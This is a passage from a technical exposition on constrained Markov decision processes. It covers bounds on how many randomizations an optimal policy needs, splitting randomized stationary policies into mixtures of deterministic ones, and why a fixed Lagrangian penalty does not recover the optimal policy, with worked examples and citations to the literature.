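$$0 = \mu(j) + \gamma\sum_{(s',a')\in P} p(j|s',a')\,x^*(s',a').$$

No term on the right is negative, so every term is zero. Since $x^*(s',a')$ is positive for every pair in $P$, $\gamma\,p(j|s',a')$ must be zero for every such pair, so no action the agent takes leads to $j$. No pair in $P$ has $j$ as its own state, so the row of $j$ has no other entries.

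That leaves at most $|V| + m$ rows with nonzero entries, so

$$|P| \le |V| + m.$$

Dividing each entry of $x^*$ by its state's total gives a randomized stationary policy whose occupancy measure is $x^*$, as the first section showed. In a visited state, this policy uses an action exactly when the state-action pair belongs to $P$. Every visited state has at least one such action. Subtracting one action per visited state leaves $|P| - |V| \le m$ randomizations, which proves the theorem.

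The three-start example, where $\gamma = 0$, illustrates the count. The optimal policy randomizes only in $s_2$. The policy's occupancy measure has four positive entries, with the following columns.

| Row | $s_1$, risky | $s_2$, risky | $s_2$, safe | $s_3$, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow equation of $s_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow equation of $s_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flow equation of $s_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
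| Budget | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of $x^*$ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

With four rows, at most four columns can be linearly independent. A policy that also randomized in $s_3$ would add a fifth column, making the columns linearly dependent.

The proof needs a separate step for unvisited states because they would otherwise weaken the bound. Suppose a machine can run fast (reward 2, cost 1) or slowly (reward 1, no cost). A third, reckless action has no reward and breaks the machine permanently. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and a budget of 1, the best policy runs the machine fast half the time and slowly half the time, so it never breaks. If we counted the flow equation of the broken state, the bound would allow three positive entries and hence two randomizations. Since that row is zero for both actions the policy uses, the true limit is two entries and one randomization.

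### Budgets that overlap

The same columns also give the exact number of randomizations. Because they are linearly independent, $|P|$ equals the rank of the table they form, and so the number of linearly independent rows. The flow rows of the visited states are linearly independent because, if we keep only one action per visited state, they become the system of equations for visit counts, which has exactly one solution when $\gamma < 1$. They therefore contribute $|V|$ to the rank. At an optimal corner, the number of randomizations, $|P| - |V|$, is the amount by which the active budget rows increase the rank beyond that of the flow rows.

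A budget row does not allow another randomization if it is a linear combination of the other rows. Suppose a robot can only turn left or right, and may do each at most half the time. Tossing a fair coin uses up both budgets, so both constraints are active, but the policy randomizes only once. The two costs sum to 1 per step under every policy, so once the first budget is tight, the second has no further effect.

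Sun and Pappas (2026) use the rank in this way in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*. In their problem, a scheduler decides in each time slot which of several changing sources to update and through which of $K$ sensors, or whether to stay idle. Each sensor has a budget for how often it may transmit, and another budget limits all transmissions together, which gives $K+1$ constraints. But at most one sensor transmits per slot, so the total number of transmissions is the sum of the numbers for each sensor, and the rank is at most $K$.

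Their theorem concerns long-run average costs and an agent that randomizes once at the start. If the active constraints have rank $r$, the agent needs at most $r+1$ deterministic policies to choose from. Sun and Pappas only sketch the proof. Its central step is the geometric counterpart of the argument above. In the uncut polytope, the optimum lies on a face with at most $r$ dimensions. If the face had more dimensions, the agent could move both ways along some direction without changing its use of any active budget, so the optimum would not be a corner.

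Using the rank always lowers the bound by one compared with counting all $K+1$ constraints. Compared with counting only the active constraints, it lowers the bound only if the individual budgets sum to the overall budget. In the numerical example of Sun and Pappas, there are two sensors, the overall budget is 0.5 transmissions per slot, and the second sensor's budget is 0.3, so all three constraints can be active only if the first sensor's budget is exactly 0.2. In their basic setup it is 0.35, so at most two constraints are active, and counting them gives the same bound as the rank. In other applications the budgets may add up by design, for example when an organization divides its entire budget among its departments. The overall limit then never requires an additional randomization.

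### Budgets that force the maximum

No smaller general bound is possible. Suppose there are $K$ start states, each with probability $1/K$, and the agent makes one decision per episode. In every state it can take a risky action with a reward of 1 or a safe action with a reward of 0. The risky action in state $i$ has a cost of 1, which counts only against budget $i$, and each budget is $1/(2K)$.

If the agent takes the risk in state $i$ with probability $q_i$, the problem is

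$$\text{maximize } \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K q_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{q_i}{K} \le \frac{1}{2K} \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Each budget limits one probability $q_i$ to at most 1/2, and the agent wants every $q_i$ to be as large as possible, so the only optimal policy sets them all to 1/2. This policy randomizes in $K$ states, uses up $K$ budgets and earns 1/2. A deterministic policy that stays within the budgets can never take a risk, so it earns nothing.

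The example also works when episodes continue after the first decision. Denardo and colleagues use a similar process with two states and a discount factor of 0.5, in which the agent stays forever in the state where it starts. If we add separate rewards and budgets for each state, the agent has to take the risky action for half of its discounted time in each state. A randomized stationary policy can do this only by choosing the risky action with probability 0.5 in both states.

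All $K$ randomizations can also occur in a single state. For example, the agent might have $K$ actions there that each earn a reward of 1 and incur a different cost, plus one action with no cost or reward. If the budgets are too small for the agent to spend all its time on the rewarding actions, an optimal policy has to use all $K+1$ actions in that state, as in the example with A, B and C.

An optimal policy needs so many randomizations because each budget covers a different part of the problem. If the $K$ start states shared one budget, the knapsack method would apply, and one randomization would be enough.

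### What the bound leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy has few randomizations. Other optimal policies may have more if there are ties. Suppose again that the risky action in $s_3$ of the three-start example has a reward of 4 instead of 2, so that a unit of cost brings the same reward in $s_2$ and $s_3$. With a budget of 1.5, the agent takes the risk in $s_1$ and can divide the remaining half unit between the other two states in any way. Taking the risk with probability 0.25 in $s_2$ and 0.375 in $s_3$ is optimal, but this policy randomizes in two states under a single constraint.

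The proof also shows how to remove the extra randomization. If an optimal solution is not a corner, it can move both ways along some direction $y$ without violating a constraint. The reward must stay the same along $y$, since otherwise moving one way would improve on the optimum. The solution can therefore move along $y$ until one of its entries reaches zero or another budget becomes active, and repeating this eventually leads to a corner. In the example, the agent then takes the risk with probability 0.5 in $s_2$ and never in $s_3$, or with probability 0.75 in $s_3$ and never in $s_2$.

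This matters when software computes the policy. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the polytope, so the policy it finds satisfies the bound. Interior-point methods approach the optimum from inside the polytope. When several solutions are optimal, these methods usually stop in the middle of the optimal set, where the policy can randomize in many states.

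The bound also does little to limit how often the agent draws a random action. A policy that randomizes in only one state draws a new action every time it visits that state. If the machine above had a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, and we read $\gamma$ as the probability of surviving each step, one randomization would mean about 100 draws in an average run. Feinberg and Shwartz point out in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that the number of draws can be infinite in a process that never stops. They show that other optimal policies, which may depend on time, need far fewer draws.

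Linearity is essential as well. Suppose that the harm from risky actions grows faster the more often the agent takes them, and that the limit in the three-start example is

$$q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_3^2 \le 1$$

instead of the budget. With the original rewards, the agent still maximizes $3q_1 + 2q_2 + \tfrac23 q_3$. The optimum is now where the probabilities are proportional to these coefficients, at

$$q_1 = \tfrac{9}{11}, \qquad q_2 = \tfrac{6}{11}, \qquad q_3 = \tfrac{2}{11}.$$

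The agent randomizes in all three states under a single constraint, and no other policy earns as much. The proof fails at the step where we move from $x^*$ by equal amounts in opposite directions. Both moves stay within the limit when its boundary is flat, but they can leave it when the boundary is curved. Limits on a policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) or on its divergence from a reference policy also have curved boundaries.

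Finally, the reward and the costs must have the same discount factor, because otherwise one occupancy measure no longer determines them all. Take one state with two actions, where acting has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and waiting has neither. Let the discount factor be 0.9 for the reward and 0.5 for the cost, with a budget of 0.75. A randomized stationary policy can act with probability 0.375 at each step, which gives an expected reward of 3.75. But acting later gives more reward per unit of cost, because the cost is discounted faster than the reward. The optimal policy waits at step 0, acts with probability 0.5 at step 1 and acts at every step from step 2 onward. Its expected cost is $0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$ and its expected reward is $0.45 + 8.1 = 8.55$.

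This policy has the form that Feinberg and Shwartz found for such problems in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995). If a feasible policy exists, some optimal policy depends only on the state and time, and from some step onward it is deterministic and no longer depends on time. Before that step, randomization adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. The bound on randomizations thus still holds, but the policy is no longer stationary. Requiring a stationary policy also makes the computation harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's 2000 result that checking feasibility is NP-hard with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints that all have different discount factors.

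### From average rewards to continuous time

Ross first proved the result in 1989, in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward per step while keeping $K$ average costs within their budgets. He assumed finitely many states and actions and a unichain process, meaning that under every deterministic policy the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. Under these assumptions, some optimal stationary policy has at most $K$ randomizations, and a linear program finds it.

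The counting argument needs only a small change for averages. The entry $x(s,a)$ is now the long-run share of time that the agent spends on a pair, and the constraints on these shares are

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad\text{for every } s, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1.$$

The last equation adds a row. But the flow equations now add up to $0 = 0$, so one of them follows from the others, and the number of independent equations is the same as before.

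The unichain assumption ensures that the shares determine the policy. Without it, an agent might start in a hall and enter one of two rooms, which it can never leave. To divide its time equally between the rooms on average, it must toss a coin in the hall. But its long-run share of time in the hall is zero, so the solution of the program doesn't specify that choice. Sun and Pappas face this difficulty because their scheduler can stop updating a source forever, which freezes the last estimate of it. In their problem, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can first steer to the right set of states and then follow its chosen policy there.

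Borkar generalized Ross's theorem to countably many states in *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994). With $m$ constraints on long-run average costs, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $m$ randomizations, under conditions that Borkar calls extremely general. The count in the finite proof doesn't carry over directly, because if the agent visits infinitely many states, $|P|$ and $|V|$ are both infinite and their difference is undefined.

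In 1996, Feinberg and Shwartz proved the theorem for discounted problems with countably many states. The set of actions can be a continuum, such as all speeds from 0 to 100, but it must be compact, which for a range of speeds means that it is bounded and includes its end points. Transition probabilities must change continuously with the action, and rewards must be upper semicontinuous. This means that if a sequence of actions approaches a limit and their rewards approach some value, the reward of the limiting action is at least that value. They note that several special cases were already known.

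Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers the number of randomizations in finite problems with discounted and average costs. In *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023) also attribute to this book the definition that counts actions beyond one per state.

Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, build on Altman's result for processes that run in continuous time. The agent acts at every moment, and the process jumps from one state to another at random times, at rates that depend on the action. Let $q(s|s',a')$ be the rate of jumps from $s'$ to $s$ when $s \neq s'$, let $q(s|s,a)$ be minus the total rate of leaving $s$, and let $\alpha > 0$ be the discount rate. The flow equations become

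$$\alpha\sum_a x(s,a) = \alpha\,\mu(s) + \sum_{s',a'} q(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \qquad\text{for every } s.$$

For a state that the agent never visits, only jump rates into that state remain on the right-hand side, and none of these is negative. The rows for such states therefore vanish as in discrete time, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Guo and Song obtain at most $N$ randomizations for finitely many states and actions, where $N$ is the number of all constraints, active or not. Most of their paper deals with much larger state spaces and with rewards and jump rates that have no upper limit. In that setting, the occupancy measure of their optimal policy is an average of the occupancy measures of $N+1$ deterministic policies.

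### A risk measure that can require one coin

An agent without a budget may also need exactly one randomization if its objective is not an expected total. Xia and colleagues study an agent whose objective is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which they define at level $\alpha$ as the average reward in the best $1-\alpha$ share of cases. (Many authors use the term for the worst cases.) One of their examples is a manager who wants to maximize profit while disregarding rare disasters that no decision could prevent.

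A single choice shows why a coin can help. Suppose that the agent can take a sure payment of 4 or a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and that it wants the highest average over the best half of cases. The sure payment gives 4. The lottery also gives 4, because the best half consists of 20 percentage points with a prize of 10 and 30 with nothing. If the agent chooses the lottery with probability $w$, the average over the best half is

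$$4 + 2.4w \ \text{ for } w \le \tfrac58, \qquad\qquad 8 - 4w \ \text{ for } w \ge \tfrac58.$$

It reaches its maximum of 5.5 at $w = 5/8$. At this point the agent receives nothing in exactly half of all cases, which are the cases the objective ignores. The agent thus behaves as if it had a budget of 1/2 for the probability of receiving nothing, and uses all of it.

Xia and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward. They assume finitely many states and actions and, under every stationary policy, a process that is unichain and does not move in fixed cycles. Some optimal stationary policy then has at most one randomization. Their proof turns the problem into a linear program by means of the formula

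$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_y \Big\{ y + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R - y,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum is at the reward level $y^*$ that separates the best cases from the rest. With $y^*$ fixed, the expression in braces is linear in the long-run shares $x$. Two additional rows ensure that $y^*$ is the right level. One requires the reward to be at most $y^*$ in at least a share $\alpha$ of cases, and the other requires it to be below $y^*$ in less than a share $\alpha$. The strict inequality needs an additional variable for the gap, which is always positive.

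So there are $|S| + 2$ independent rows, and a corner has at most $|S| + 2$ positive entries. The gap variable takes up one, which leaves $|S| + 1$ for the state-action pairs, one more than the number of states. The proof assumes here that the agent spends a positive share of its time in every state, which a unichain process doesn't guarantee. The conclusion holds without this assumption, because the flow rows of unvisited states vanish here too.

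Xia and Glynn proved in 2022 that an agent minimizing the same measure never needs to randomize. Minimizing CVaR means minimizing over both $y$ and the policy, in either order. For every fixed $y$, choosing the policy is an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal deterministic policy. In the lottery example, the average over the best half is 4 at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ and higher everywhere in between, so a minimizing agent chooses one of the two options with certainty. Xia and colleagues explain intuitively that randomizing makes outcomes more diverse, which benefits a risk-seeking agent and harms a risk-averse one.

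## Randomizing once at the start or at every visit

An agent can choose a deterministic policy with one random draw before the start, instead of randomizing at every visit. Both methods can achieve the same expected reward and expected costs, but usually with different probabilities. Single runs can also turn out very differently.

### Staying or leaving

Suppose an agent is in a state where it can stay or leave. Each stay has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while leaving has neither and ends the process. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 10/11. Since reward and cost are equal, any policy that uses the whole budget is optimal.

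One such policy stays with probability 1/2 at each visit. The agent is then still there at step $t$ with probability $(1/2)^t$ and stays once more with probability 1/2, so its expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.9^t \left(\tfrac12\right)^{t+1} = \frac{1/2}{1-0.45} = \frac{10}{11}.$$

The only two deterministic policies are to stay forever, which has a cost of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and to leave at once, which has a cost of 0. If the agent chooses between them with a fair coin before the start, its expected cost is 5, five and a half times the budget. To bring the expected cost down to the budget of 10/11, it must choose to stay forever with probability 1/11 and otherwise leave at once.

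The weight on staying is so small because the initial draw commits the agent for the whole run. If the draw selects staying, the agent accumulates 10 discounted stays, whereas a coin tossed at each visit commits it for only one step. A fair draw at the start has the same expected cost as staying with probability 10/11 at each visit.

Under both the mixture with weights 1/11 and 10/11 and the policy that randomizes at every visit, the expected discounted number of stays is 10/11, and the expected discounted number of departures is also 10/11. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, so all their expected discounted totals are equal, not only the cost.

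### The splitting formula

Denardo and colleagues give a formula for the weights in the general discounted case. Let $\sigma$ be a randomized stationary policy and $y$ a state that it visits. For each action $a$ available in $y$, let $\sigma[y,a]$ be the policy that always takes $a$ in $y$ and behaves like $\sigma$ everywhere else. As before, $x_\sigma(y,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that $\sigma$ takes $a$ in $y$, and $m_{\sigma[y,a]}(y)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $y$ under $\sigma[y,a]$. (Denardo and colleagues write $Q$ and $q$ for $x$ and $m$.) An agent that draws one of the policies $\sigma[y,a]$ before the start, with probabilities

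$$w(a) = \frac{x_\sigma(y,a)}{m_{\sigma[y,a]}(y)},$$

has the same occupancy measure as $\sigma$. For staying and leaving, the formula gives the weights found above.

| | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at each visit, $\sigma(a\mid y)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Times $\sigma$ takes the action, $x_\sigma(y,a)$ | 10/11 | 10/11 |
| Visits if the agent always takes it, $m_{\sigma[y,a]}(y)$ | 10 | 1 |
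| Weight in the initial draw, $w(a)$ | 1/11 | 10/11 |

The formula works because each run can be split at the visits to $y$. All these policies behave alike until the first visit, and after the agent takes a particular action in $y$, they behave alike until the next visit. The agent's average behavior outside $y$ therefore depends only on the expected number of times it takes each action in $y$. If the agent draws a policy before the start, it takes $a$ in $y$ only if it has drawn $\sigma[y,a]$, so the expected count is $w(a)\,m_{\sigma[y,a]}(y)$. The formula makes this equal to $x_\sigma(y,a)$. No other weights do, so the weights are unique.

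The weights must also add up to 1. Read $\gamma$ as the probability of surviving each step, let $h$ be the probability that a run reaches $y$, and let $g(a)$ be the probability that it returns to $y$ after the agent takes $a$ there. An agent that always takes $a$ in $y$ visits the state $h(1 + g(a) + g(a)^2 + \dots) = h/(1-g(a))$ times on average. Under $\sigma$, the probability of returning is the average $\bar g = \sum_a \sigma(a|y)\,g(a)$, so $\sigma$ visits $y$ an average of $h/(1-\bar g)$ times. Hence

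$$\sum_a w(a) = \sum_a \sigma(a|y)\,\frac{h}{1-\bar g}\cdot\frac{1-g(a)}{h} = \frac{1-\bar g}{1-\bar g} = 1.$$

This calculation also shows that the weights equal the action probabilities when every action is equally likely to lead back to $y$. In the three-start example, the run ends after one decision, so a coin tossed in $s_2$ and a coin tossed before the start need the same bias. The same is true of the machine that runs fast or slowly, because its speed doesn't affect its next state. Otherwise, an action that leads back to $y$ more often than average has a lower weight in the initial draw than its probability at each visit.

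### Policies with several randomizations

The formula removes the randomness in one state. Applying it separately to ten states, each randomizing between two actions, would produce $2^{10} = 1024$ deterministic policies, but eleven are enough. In general, Denardo and colleagues show that a randomized stationary policy with $M$ randomizations has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of at most $M+1$ deterministic policies.

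Their algorithm constructs the mixture one policy at a time. It starts with any deterministic policy $\varphi$ that uses only actions that $\sigma$ also uses, and gives it the largest weight $\alpha$ for which $x_\sigma - \alpha x_\varphi$ has no negative entries. The remainder, divided by $1-\alpha$, still satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. At least one action that $\sigma$ used no longer appears in the remainder, which removes at least one randomization. The algorithm replaces that action in $\varphi$ with one that still appears there and repeats the step. After at most $M$ rounds, the remainder corresponds to a deterministic policy, which receives the rest of the weight.

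The version of the three-start example with a tie illustrates this. The risky action in $s_3$ had a reward of 4, and one optimal policy took the risk always in $s_1$, with probability 0.25 in $s_2$ and with probability 0.375 in $s_3$. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that takes every risk. It gives this policy a weight of 0.25, which accounts for the full probability of the risky action in $s_2$, so the next policy is safe there. That policy gets a weight of 0.125, which brings the risky action in $s_3$ to its full probability of 0.375. The remaining weight of 0.625 goes to the policy that takes the risk only in $s_1$.

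| Takes the risk in | Weight | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| $s_1$ and $s_3$ | 0.125 | 1.67 |
| $s_1$ | 0.625 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 |

Each policy in this list differs from the next in only one state. Denardo and colleagues prove that such a list always exists, although it may have to include policies with zero weight. This happens in their two-state process from the last section, where the agent never leaves its starting state. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose between two actions in each state, two opposite policies with a weight of 1/2 each give the right occupancy measure, but they differ in both states. The list therefore needs a policy between them, which must have zero weight because the first policy's actions in both states are used up at the same moment.

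This and the theorem of the last section explain why an optimal mixture under $K$ constraints needs at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. Feinberg and Shwartz had proved this bound in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* for countably many states, but without the property that neighbouring policies differ in only one state.

Converting in the opposite direction can increase the number of randomizations. If an agent draws one of two deterministic policies at the start, and the two differ in ten states, the matching randomized stationary policy may have to randomize in all ten.

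### Mixing priority rules

Choosing a deterministic policy at random once at the start is especially convenient when the deterministic policies have a simple form that randomizing in individual states would destroy. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* studies such a case. A decision maker has several projects, called bandits, and works on one at each step. That project earns a reward and moves to a new state, while the others stay unchanged. The joint state consists of the states of all projects, so ten projects with ten states each give $10^{10}$ joint states.

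Without constraints, a priority rule is optimal. It ranks every state of every project in a single list and always assigns work to the project whose current state ranks highest. In the example, a list of 100 entries determines the choice in all ten billion joint states.

With $W$ constraints, some optimal policy picks one of $W+1$ priority rules at random, once, at the start. The paper finds these rules by column generation, a method for linear programs with too many variables to list. The method starts with a mixture of rules that satisfies the constraints. Solving the linear program for the mixture's weights also gives a multiplier for each constrained quantity. Adding these quantities, times their multipliers, to the reward gives a problem without constraints, and the method computes the best priority rule for that problem. If this rule earns no more adjusted reward than the rules already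 in the mixture, the mixture is optimal. Otherwise the rule enters the mixture, usually in place of another, and the method computes new multipliers.

This takes far less work than solving the usual linear program over state-action pairs, which would have ten billion flow equations in the example. The program for the mixture has only $W+1$ rows, and the work to find the best priority rule grows with the sum of the cubes of the projects' state counts, which here is $10\cdot 10^3 = 10{,}000$.

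If there is only one constraint, the two priority rules in the mixture can be chosen to differ only by a swap of two neighbours in the ranking. Two rules that are optimal at the same price can differ only in how they order states that are tied at that price. Swapping neighbours one pair at a time turns one ranking into the other, and every ranking along the way is also optimal at that price. At some swap the constrained quantity crosses its limit, and a mixture of the rankings just before and after that swap is optimal.

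With two constraints this can fail. In the paper's example there are three projects, each with one state, and the run ends after one choice. The first project earns the reward to be maximized, and the other two each earn one of the constrained quantities. The expected values of these quantities must be at least 0.3 and 0.1. The optimal policy chooses the projects with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so each project must top some ranking in the mixture. But exchanging neighbours can bring only the second project in a ranking to the top. After one such exchange, the former top project is second, so one more exchange can't bring the third project to the top.

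### Two meanings of "combination"

Some papers use "combination of deterministic policies" to describe an optimal policy that randomizes at every visit. González-Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, study long-run average costs with $m$ constraints and a continuum of states. They show that some optimal policy is a "convex combination of at most $m+1$ deterministic policies". By their definition, the agent draws one of $m+1$ deterministic rules at every step, with the same weights in every state, and follows it for that step only.

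A combination of staying and leaving in this sense, with weights of 1/2, randomizes at every visit and has an expected cost of 10/11. If a programmer misreads it as a single draw at the start, the expected cost is 5.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, also consider policies that randomize at every visit. A chattering policy randomizes in each state among the actions of a few deterministic rules, with probabilities that may differ from state to state. They prove that a chattering policy with $d+1$ rules can match any $d$ expected totals of any given policy. The result holds for processes that end, on very general state spaces, provided that long runs become unlikely at a common rate under all policies. Discounted problems are a special case.

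With $K$ constraints and one reward there are $K+1$ totals, so this result alone gives $K+2$ rules. An optimal policy needs at most $K+1$ because its totals lie on the boundary of the achievable set, whereas those of an arbitrary policy may lie in the interior.

### What changes without discounting

Without discounting, randomizing at every visit can achieve an expected cost that randomizing once at the start cannot. Suppose the discount factor in the stay-or-leave example is 1. An agent that stays with probability 1/2 at each visit stays once on average, so its expected cost is 1. Leaving immediately has a cost of 0, and staying forever has an infinite cost. A mixture of these two policies therefore has an infinite expected cost if it gives staying any positive weight, and a cost of 0 otherwise.

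With a discount factor below 1, the occupancy measures in this example form a line segment between those of the two deterministic policies, so every point on it is an average of the two end points. At a discount factor of 1, the finite occupancy measures form a half-line that starts at the policy of leaving at once and has no second end point. The failure occurs because the points beyond the start are not averages of end points.

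*Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes*, by Feinberg and Rothblum, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for splitting a policy at a single state when rewards are not discounted. In such problems, a history-dependent policy may not even have an equivalent stationary policy. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) constructs processes in which no randomized stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as a particular time-dependent policy.

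The result on optimal mixtures still holds under further assumptions. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) considers processes that can reach a final state where no further costs arise. It allows policies that never reach this state, but assumes that policies with an infinite expected number of steps are not optimal. If the agent minimizes one nonnegative cost and $J$ others have budgets, then under mild conditions some mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies is optimal. This doesn't contradict the example, because the agent there maximizes a reward for staying, which would be a negative cost.

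### Equal averages, different runs

Even with discounting, equal occupancy measures guarantee only equal averages. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two ways of randomizing between staying and leaving have the same expected cost of 10/11, but the costs of single runs are distributed differently. Under the mixture, one run in eleven costs 10 and the others cost nothing, so the standard deviation is 2.87. If the agent tosses a coin at each visit, the standard deviation is only 1.18, and a cost above 5 requires at least seven stays in a row, which happens in one run out of 128. The share of runs that exceed the budget also depends on the form of randomization.

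The difference arises because an occupancy measure adds up how often each state-action pair occurs but does not record which pairs occur together in the same run. An agent that has stayed once will stay forever under the mixture, but under the stationary policy it still leaves at the next visit with probability 1/2, even after staying ten times.

Changing the weights cannot remove this difference. Denardo and colleagues cite a 1987 counterexample by Feinberg, in which a process has only two deterministic stationary policies and no mixture of them has the same distribution over runs as any policy that truly randomizes. The example of staying and leaving has the same property. If the agent flips a fair coin at each visit, it stays once and then leaves in a quarter of runs. Each deterministic policy takes the same action at every visit, so no mixture of them can produce such a run.

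A mixture of deterministic policies can reproduce the runs if the policies may depend on time. Before the start, the agent can toss a coin for every combination of time and state, write the results in a table, and then look up each action when it needs it. A run passes through each combination at most once, so the runs have the same distribution as if the agent had tossed the coins along the way. In the example, the agent only has to draw the number of stays, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on.

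Denardo and colleagues report that Feinberg proved in 1996 that every policy is a mixture of deterministic policies in this sense, if the deterministic policies may depend on the full history. But the mixture may then require infinitely many policies, so the bound of $M+1$ no longer applies. An agent that cares only about expected totals can use a few stationary policies, but one that cares about the variance or the worst case can't freely switch between randomizing once and randomizing at every visit.

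### Randomizing only in the first steps

An agent that can keep track of time has a third option, which needs few random draws and often makes the cost vary much less between runs. In the stay-or-leave example, it can stay at step 0 with probability 10/11 and leave at step 1 if it is still there. The expected cost is still 10/11 and the occupancy measure is the same, but no run costs more than 1, and the standard deviation of the cost is 0.29.

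The same idea works for any discounted problem with one constraint. The optimum lies on an edge between two deterministic policies that differ in a single state $y$. One of them, $\varphi$, exceeds the budget, and the other, $\psi$, stays within it. Every policy that uses only the actions of these two, no matter when it chooses between them, has an occupancy measure on the same edge, so its expected cost determines its expected reward. Any such policy that meets the budget exactly is therefore optimal.

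Suppose the agent follows $\varphi$ for $n$ steps and $\psi$ from then on. With $n = 0$ the cost is within the budget, and as $n$ grows it approaches the cost of $\varphi$, which is too high. So for some $n$, following $\varphi$ for $n$ steps keeps the cost within the budget, but following it for $n+1$ steps does not. These two plans differ only in what the agent does in $y$ at step $n$. If the agent randomizes between the two actions there with the right probability, the cost equals the budget. The agent randomizes only if it is in $y$ at step $n$, so it does so at most once per run.

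Feinberg and Shwartz proved the general version for $K$ constraints. The last section described this result for different discount factors, and they note in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* that it was new even for a single discount factor. The agent follows a deterministic policy from some step $N$ onward. Before that step, randomization adds at most $K$ actions in total across all time-state pairs. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, changes over time also add at most $K$ actions in total.

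A run passes through each combination at most once, so the agent makes at most $K$ random draws per run, whereas a randomized stationary policy has no such limit.

The machine that runs fast at a cost of 1 per step or slowly at no cost shows how large the difference can be. Let the discount factor be 0.99 and the budget 50, which is half the discounted cost of always running fast. The agent can meet this budget by tossing a fair coin at each step to choose the speed, or by tossing one before the start and keeping the chosen speed throughout. It can also run fast for 68 steps, run fast at the next step with probability 0.97, and run slowly from then on.

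| Policy | Random draws per run | Expected discounted cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of always fast and always slow | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Fair coin at every step | no limit | 50 | 3.5 |
| One draw after 68 fast steps | 1 | 50 | 0.09 |

The mixture and the time-dependent policy both use a single random draw, but the draw decides the entire run in the mixture and only one step in the time-dependent policy. However, the time-dependent policy must keep track of the time step, and it treats the same state differently early and late in a run. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the switch may come very late.

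Computing such a policy takes more than solving one linear program, since the agent also needs to know when to switch. Feinberg and Shwartz describe an algorithm, and *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves it by studying how the optimal randomized stationary policy changes with the budgets.

The construction depends on discounting, which gives the first $N$ steps a positive share of the total. In a long-run average, those steps have no weight. If the process is unichain, a policy that is deterministic from step $N$ onward has the same average reward and costs as that deterministic policy alone, so randomizing only in the first $N$ steps can't help it meet a budget. An agent with a budget on long-run average cost can still choose randomly among deterministic policies once before the start, or keep randomizing for as long as the process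 runs.

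## Why a fixed penalty on the cost does not yield the optimal policy

However an agent randomizes, it has to find the right probabilities. One approach is to drop the budget, subtract a multiplier $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and solve the resulting unconstrained MDP. With the right $\lambda$, this gives the optimal reward but in general not the optimal policy.

### The tie at the right multiplier

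In the three-start example, the penalized reward of the risky action is $9-3\lambda$ in $s_1$, $6-3\lambda$ in $s_2$ and $2-2\lambda$ in $s_3$. The penalized reward of the safe action is always 0, so the agent takes the risky action wherever its penalized reward is positive.

| Multiplier | Takes the risk in | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | all three | 2.67 | 5.67 |
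| between 1 and 2 | $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 2 | 5 |
| between 2 and 3 | $s_1$ | 1 | 3 |
| above 3 | no state | 0 | 0 |

The budget is 1.5, but no row has that cost. As $\lambda$ passes 2, the cost drops directly from 2 to 1. At $\lambda = 2$, the risky and safe actions in $s_2$ both have a penalized reward of 0, so an agent that always takes the risk in $s_1$ and never in $s_3$ has a total penalized reward of 1 whatever it does in $s_2$. If it takes the risk in $s_2$ with probability $q_2$, its cost is $1+q_2$, which ranges from 1 to 2. The optimal policy has $q_2 = 1/2$, but its penalized reward is the same as for every other value of $q_2$. Software that breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list will return a policy with a cost of 1 or 2.

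On the graph of cost and reward, policies with equal penalized reward lie on a line with slope $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2$, the highest such line that touches the polygon contains the edge from $(1,3)$ to $(2,5)$.

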